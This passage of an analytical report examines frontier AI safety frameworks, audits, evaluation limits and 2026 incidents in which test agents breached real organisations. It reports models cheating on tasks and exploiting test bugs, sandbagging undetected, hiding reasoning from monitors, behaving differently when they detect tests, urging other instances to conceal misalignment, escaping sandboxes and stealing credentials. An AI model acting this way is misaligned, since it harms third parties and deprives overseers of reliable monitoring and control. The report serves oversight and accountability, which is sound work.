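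The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses misalignment in a section labeled exploratory. The warning sign is a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company could no longer rule out that the model would undermine human control.

The three also differ on automated research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, runs at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. For example, if computing normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so an 81-fold gain in one year would count as double the rate.

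Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely kept progress steady as other sources of progress ran out. That makes sense for detecting a sudden acceleration, but it is less helpful for telling whether people still understand the research, since AI could take over most of the work without changing the pace.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress for half a year, it would reach Anthropic's speed threshold but not OpenAI's. DeepMind has one level for AI that accelerates progress substantially beyond historical rates and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost.

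These definitions will soon matter. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI self-improvement, had not always noticed past accelerations immediately, and was considering changing its policy. Crossing the threshold could make outside review compulsory, so Anthropic itself would be deciding whether to trigger that review.

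### Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long self-assessment of this kind. Its section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and had not yet released but was already using heavily inside the company. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a worse rating, but a one-word rating doesn't commit anyone to a number, as the "1 in 100" in the invented assurance does.

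Anthropic argues that its models lack the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, that they are unlikely to be inclined to, and that safeguards would probably stop them if they tried. On inclination, it concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, rather than only in certain situations. Anthropic knows of some misalignment in its models but says that the expected harm from it is low.

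An outsider could repeat only parts of this:

| Anthropic's claim | What it relies on | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Assessment of what the models can do without being noticed | Only on models the outsider can use, which in August excluded Model 2 |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Partly, by testing the released ones |
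| | Experience with training processes designed adversarially | On openly available models, but not on Claude |
| | Analysis of how Anthropic trained these models | No, because the methods are confidential |
| | An alignment assessment | Some tests of behaviour, on released models |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm | Monitoring, sandboxes and code review | No, not without access to Anthropic's systems |
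| Anthropic has considered the right threats | Reasoning about how harm could come about | Yes, a reader can look for gaps |

Each of the four lines of evidence on pervasive misalignment is weaker than the overall conclusion, and two of them make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if the pieces don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each line had a 30% chance of looking reassuring even if the model were badly misaligned. If the four were independent, all of them would mislead in under 1% of such cases (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). If they shared a flaw, the figure could be close to 30%. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic mentions, is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

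Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. That may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers published all 780 scores, one per company for each criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so others can dispute individual judgements.

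Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. On risk treatment, the researchers looked for "assurance processes", which provide positive evidence of safety when containment and restrictions on use are not enough. They found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

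The study measures what companies have promised on paper, so a careful developer that writes little down would score badly, and one that ignored an excellent policy would score well. The benchmark also comes from earlier work led by one of the study's authors, so it isn't a neutral industry standard.

Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and updated it four more times by July. The new Risk Reports and the trust's power to request outside reviews might raise its score. The framework's reliance on competitors' behaviour might lower it, since Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to rivals could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the latest published version appears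 to be from April 2025.

Anthropic now also sets itself public safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company met a goal for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. It had compared its automated search with what outside participants in its bug bounty programme found. A company's assessment of itself is more credible when it uses outsiders' results as a benchmark than when it uses only its own. But this goal concerned misuse by people, and a comparable benchmark for loss of control would be much harder to find.

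### What internal audit would add

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. An internal auditor examines whether an organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board, so the managers responsible for those controls can't hide the findings. Listed companies and banks routinely have such auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels at which internal audit could work in an AI company.

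An audit of a model checks whether its dangerous-capability tests and safeguards are sound. It gives the most direct evidence, but that evidence goes out of date fastest, and the specialists needed to produce it are scarce. An audit of the surrounding systems checks whether logging, access controls and monitoring work in daily use. An audit of governance checks whether anyone can override a release decision, and whether warnings reach the people who should act on them.

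The events of July show why the second kind is useful. An auditor who had compared OpenAI's list of running models with its list of monitored ones might have noticed the gap before the agents reached Hugging Face. The auditor would not have needed to know anything about the models' aims.

Internal auditors have continuous access and can see far more than most outsiders, but the company employs them or chooses the firm that does the work. Gomez and colleagues note that it is hard to keep them independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Their assurance goes to the board, and the public is no better informed unless the board publishes it.

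### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and commits each to four layers of control:

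1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
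4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The second and fourth layers together come close to internal audit, as long as the internal team doesn't answer to the people whose work it checks. The first layer clearly covers breaches like the one in July. None of the four layers mentions automated AI research, or what a company should do if it lost control of a system and couldn't regain it.

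Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help set the standards for judging their own models. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

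Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended. It might, if the companies publish their auditors' findings, but none of the four layers requires them to.

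## What can tests show about loss of control?

Even a published audit can report only what the auditor's tests could detect. Developers, public testing institutes and independent auditors all face this limit because they run broadly the same kinds of tests on the same models. Independence matters a good deal because it makes a tester less likely to hide a bad result, but it doesn't help the tester recognize a dangerous model that passes the tests.

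### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do if it tries, while a propensity is something it tends to do without anyone asking. A model might be able to copy itself to another computer and never do so, or it might try repeatedly and lack the skill. Showing that a model lacks either the skill or the tendency could support an assurance, but testers have to establish the two differently. They can measure a capability by giving the model clear instructions, good tools and many attempts. An instruction to misbehave would spoil a test of propensity, so for that they have to build a situation in which the model could misbehave and then watch what it does.

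METR (2026) concentrated on capability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It thinks that capability matters more than alignment in limiting the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

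| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the tests' reliable range |

Each row is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have managed honestly if there had been no shortcut, so the lowest figure may be too low. The highest figure treats skill at finding shortcuts as if it were skill at the work, though finding shortcuts may be just what worries people about loss of control. By leaving out the attempts that involved cheating, METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. A law that demanded extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under the last two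 scoring rules but not the first.

METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That seems a reasonable judgement, but the outside body's conclusion rested partly on the developer's own numbers.

### Three thousand clean runs

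If a model does something dangerous in a test, the testers know that it can. If it doesn't, the danger may be absent, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back. Dangerous behavior in a test can therefore settle a decision against release, but clean results can't show with the same certainty that a model is safe. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without permission.

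Clean results do put a ceiling on how often a model fails. Let $p$ be the chance of failure on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A developer whose agents complete a million runs a day could see 1,000 failures a day from a model that had passed every test. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests haven't ruled out 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean runs, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion.

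A bound of 0.1% might be acceptable for an agent that sometimes books the wrong train, but it is useless for irreversible harm. Supporting even the modest invented promise about Model M in this way, that the chance of an unauthorised change in six months is below 1 in 100, would take about 300 six-month periods without such a change, or 150 years of operation.

The formula also makes test results look more reassuring than they should, because it assumes that the runs are independent and represent the situations the model will encounter in use. Neither assumption holds well for agents.

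Repeated runs of the same test scenario are not independent. The security company Gray Swan recorded a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Since that rate is below 1 in 25, Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. Repeating scenarios is sensible, but a tester learns less from running 30 scenarios 100 times each than from running 3,000 different scenarios. If the model always responded to a given scenario in the same way, the 3,000 runs would give no more information than 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

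All deployed copies of a model share the same flaws, so an unusual situation that makes one copy fail will probably make many fail at once. Copies can also influence one another. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Failures that might be a nuisance when spread over a thousand unrelated jobs could be a loss of control if a thousand agents failed together.

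Tests fail to represent real use because people give agents longer jobs, new tools and access to systems that the testers never saw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model the company had trained for long-running tasks failed, during limited internal use, in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The new tests cover the failures that OpenAI has seen, but the next model may fail in other ways.

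The most dangerous situations are also the hardest to reproduce in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks its evaluators test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for. A model given such a task could therefore reasonably suspect that it was being tested, however realistic the details.

### Models that recognise tests

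That suspicion is often correct. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of proprietary models, the newest scored highest.

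This measures a capability, since the researchers asked the question directly. A model that can spot a test when asked might not do so unprompted. The method also has a weakness, in that the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, though Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. On a test of whether agents respect warnings, success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in comparable work in OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning,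 the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The model's behavior depended on its guess about what the test measured. Models that correctly guessed they should heed the warning did so 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so presumably distrusted the warning, heeded it only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this experimentally. Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

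The tests matched real cases approximately, and six models are a small sample. The models looked worse in the tests than they were in use, partly because they guessed wrong. That is less reassuring than it seems, because a later model that guesses right could look better in a test than it is in use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) already provides a hint of this. peralice added one line to a task on which Anthropic's models tended to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It fits the OpenAI result fairly well, because the added line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence.

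Other evidence suggests that test awareness has a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Developers could help settle this by reporting how much awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell in which direction to correct the other results.

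Outsiders meet the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. The evaluator's identity may itself affect the result. In August, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept a set of tasks the same and varied only whom the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

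Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right. Real use gives a more accurate picture of ordinary behaviour, but testers need to find catastrophic failures before they happen in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also required logs of real use, which outsiders can see only if the developer shares them.

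### Reading a model's reasoning

If behaviour in a test can mislead, testers will want to know why a model behaved as it did. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read those steps for signs of trouble. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to do so.

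OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease" from the system card. The trade outlet Forkast reports that scores for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

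These findings mostly show what the model is able to do. OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Results on the propensity to misbehave improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

A falling number of flags is clear evidence of improvement only if the monitor still catches misbehaviour as reliably as before. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, the number of flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. This may not be what happened with Astra, and how much of the fall it could explain depends on how much the flags relied on the chain of thought.

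METR had anticipated the problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports cheating would probably catch worse things too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. It added that traditional testing before release cannot settle whether such models behave better or just hide their faults, because answering that question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

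Design choices could make a model's written reasoning even less informative. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of its reasoning can happen in numbers that nobody can read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the risk that other companies would follow its example until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

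### Building a case from more than tests

A safety case can combine test results with other evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers, too, should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

For a training run of a hypothetical Model M, the claim might be that M cannot reach the live internet. The argument would be that every connection out of the training cluster passes through one gateway, and the gateway blocks all traffic from M. The evidence would be a map of the network and the records of a team that spent a month trying to get out of the cluster.

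A critic can then ask whether the map shows every connection. A developer's own map might omit a route like the one OpenAI's agents took in July, through another company's software. If the map is complete, the argument covers situations that nobody tested, so it can support a stronger claim than a count of test runs without incident. The argument also doesn't depend on the model's propensities. A claim that M wouldn't undermine its overseers if it had the chance is much harder to support, because most of the evidence would have to come from propensity tests and monitors.

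On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

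The guidelines address several of the weaknesses above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track whether models recognise tests and would block progress beyond set thresholds. Automated graders would not see the chain of thought, to avoid teaching a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Developers would keep agents' records in an unalterable form, and a live monitor could pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

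By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that the September plan might not be enough but would be a great advance on current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. A written safety case makes a weak step in the argument easier to find, but someone outside the project still has to read it and needs the authority to reject it.

### Perplexity as a common limit

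OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds concern when developers should have to make such a case. When a model predicts the next word in a text, it gives each possible word a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

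OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until people's ability to monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

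Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into different tokens, the words or parts of words that they predict. Suppose a second model gives the three-word text above the same overall probability, 1/64, but splits it into six tokens. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, and lower is better, although both models predicted the text equally well. Laboratories could correct for this by measuring per character, but the choice of text would still matter, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than novels.

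Outsiders cannot check the scores as long as OpenAI measures them on its internal code. If everyone used a public text instead, models might already have trained on it, in which case their scores would partly measure memorization. A trusted body could run every laboratory's models on a secret text, but the laboratories would have to give it access to unreleased models.

Perplexity can miss a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score might have permitted most of that progress without triggering any review. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict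 a text perfectly, but the floor's level is unknown. OpenAI expects small improvements near it to bring larger gains in intelligence.

Developers could use perplexity to decide when to stop and check a model, but they would need other evidence to decide whether to go on, because perplexity doesn't measure what a model tends to do or how well its safeguards work. At OpenAI's first threshold, that evidence would mainly be about how well the model can be monitored. Yet Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further as models approach the 0.70 to 0.68 range, and models to get better at recognising tests. The evidence developers need to pass the limit may therefore become harder to obtain just as they reach it.

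## How far have developers' own assurances held?

Tests can't settle whether a model is safe, so a developer's record matters a good deal. That record covers how well the developer has contained its systems so far, and how soon it noticed and reported its failures.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents in its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by autonomous AI agents that the company had detected earlier that week and reported to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been defeated or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. It did not suggest that the agents came from a leading developer's own test. When Hugging Face first asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, they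 refused because their safeguards did not distinguish victims from attackers. OpenAI had switched off some of its own safeguards for the test that led to the intrusion.

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face when it asked the company to revoke credentials the agents had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already done so after the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI went public the next day, and other developers began searching their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) gives most of the dates. The Straits Times reported that Meta also found breaches it had not known about.

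| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories | Three models each entered the real systems of a different organisation | Breaches of which Meta had been unaware |
| When | 11–13 July | The earliest in April | Before Meta's review |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in its review | Meta, in its review |
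| When the developer knew | 20 July | 23–24 July | After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
| When it told others | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July | The public by mid-September |

IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour before it disappeared. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed the breaches.

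The invented assurance about Model M committed its developer to publishing any unauthorised change within 72 hours. OpenAI disclosed its breach ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed at least three months after its earliest breach, so both would have broken that promise. If the 72 hours had started when each company found out, OpenAI would have met the deadline, but Anthropic would have missed it, having taken six days and spent part of that time contacting the victims. A deadline that starts at discovery favours companies that don't look hard for breaches.

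### The warnings inside OpenAI

The week between the breach and its discovery was not OpenAI's first chance to act. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records a series of earlier warnings:

- **May:** Agents in training began leaving one another messages in an internal software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and at around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.
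- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software store. They took it offline and made repairs.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

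OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. An executive who had told the public on 7 July that the tests were safely contained could therefore have been sincere, because the evidence against that statement, though already inside the company, had not reached the people who would have needed it.

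Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the breach. Six days later, they found another version still running and shut it down too.

OpenAI had intended the tests to be isolated from the internet. It still called the test environment "secure" in a heading of its technical report, published six weeks after the breach. Anthropic had rated the risk of tampering by its models "very low", but that rating no longer held by the end of the summer.

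Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. If these claims are right, the companies' assurances to customers may have held. But the agents that harmed Hugging Face came from OpenAI's laboratory rather than a released product, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards there to see what the models could do.

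### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some observers consider these problems fairly ordinary. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times, blames flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known practices, such as standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring. It adds that AI-enabled hacks have used traditional methods faster or more skilfully, rather than radically new ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends old remedies, including short-lived credentials and the fewest possible permissions, and says that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new.

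OpenAI's chronology supports much of this reading. Stopping the test on 27 June required no advance in AI safety research. Anthropic's models could reach real organisations because of how people had set up the tests, and once Anthropic looked, it found all three breaches in about a day.

The ordinary reading fits less well with what happened after the repairs of 5 and 6 July. Security staff made those repairs using known practices, and the agents got round them within days by finding another flaw that nobody had known about. In defence of the ordinary reading, OpenAI probably should have removed the vulnerable software from the test environment altogether, as it later did. But that means organisations have to apply known practices much more strictly against these models than most of them manage.

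Anthropic's models also behaved differently from one another after similar mistakes by their testers. All three started out believing that they were in a simulation. The internal research model stopped when it realised that it wasn't, while Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 showed what Anthropic called "motivated reasoning", according to Fortune (2026), and kept believing that it was in a simulation. The three had different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the faulty sandbox that let a model reach a real company doesn't explain why one model stopped and another continued.

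OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reported. It also calls the incident an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The claim that this combination was rare is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own chronology, which shows agents meeting impossible tasks and leaving messages in May, and with its finding that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident.

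The explanation that ordinary faults caused the breaches is the more hopeful one for the long run, because companies can fix such faults. But it also counts against the developers' past assurances. If well-known precautions would have prevented the breaches, the companies asking for the public's trust had not taken them.

### A pledge that became conditional

Developers can also weaken an assurance by rewriting it, even when no incident has occurred. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and instead made promises that depend on its competitors.

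The case for the change is that a company which stops alone leaves AI development to others. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his November essay. He thinks that a careful company can move the rest of the industry towards better practices, most strongly if it is in the lead, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the race. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called RogerDearnaley illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. If the chance that things go well is about 80% when Anthropic develops AI quickly and only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

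That conclusion holds only if nobody follows. Suppose instead that Anthropic's stopping had a probability $q$ of persuading the others to slow down, and that slow development had a 95% chance of going well. Stopping would be the better choice if

$$0.95q + 0.60(1-q) > 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.57$$

A 57% chance of being followed is a lot to hope for in a commercial race, so the argument holds, at least with these numbers. The gap between 80% and 60% is its weaker point, because any developer can believe it is 20 points safer than its rivals. If they all believe this, each will have a good reason to continue.

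The new pledge is also harder for the public to check. To tell whether a company had broken the old one, an outsider needed to know only whether it had carried on without adequate safeguards. Now the outsider must also know how far ahead the company is and what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's proposal in June for a global mechanism to slow AI had the same difficulty, since it required the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's sceptical blog post, calls it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

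### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

Developers have nevertheless stopped work several times. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

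Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to work at OpenAI, wrote in a post that Fortune quoted, "Next time let's do it proactively". The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI found the model's deceptiveness in its own tests and acted before any customer had used it.

Anthropic's delay to its next model was also proactive, by its own account. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

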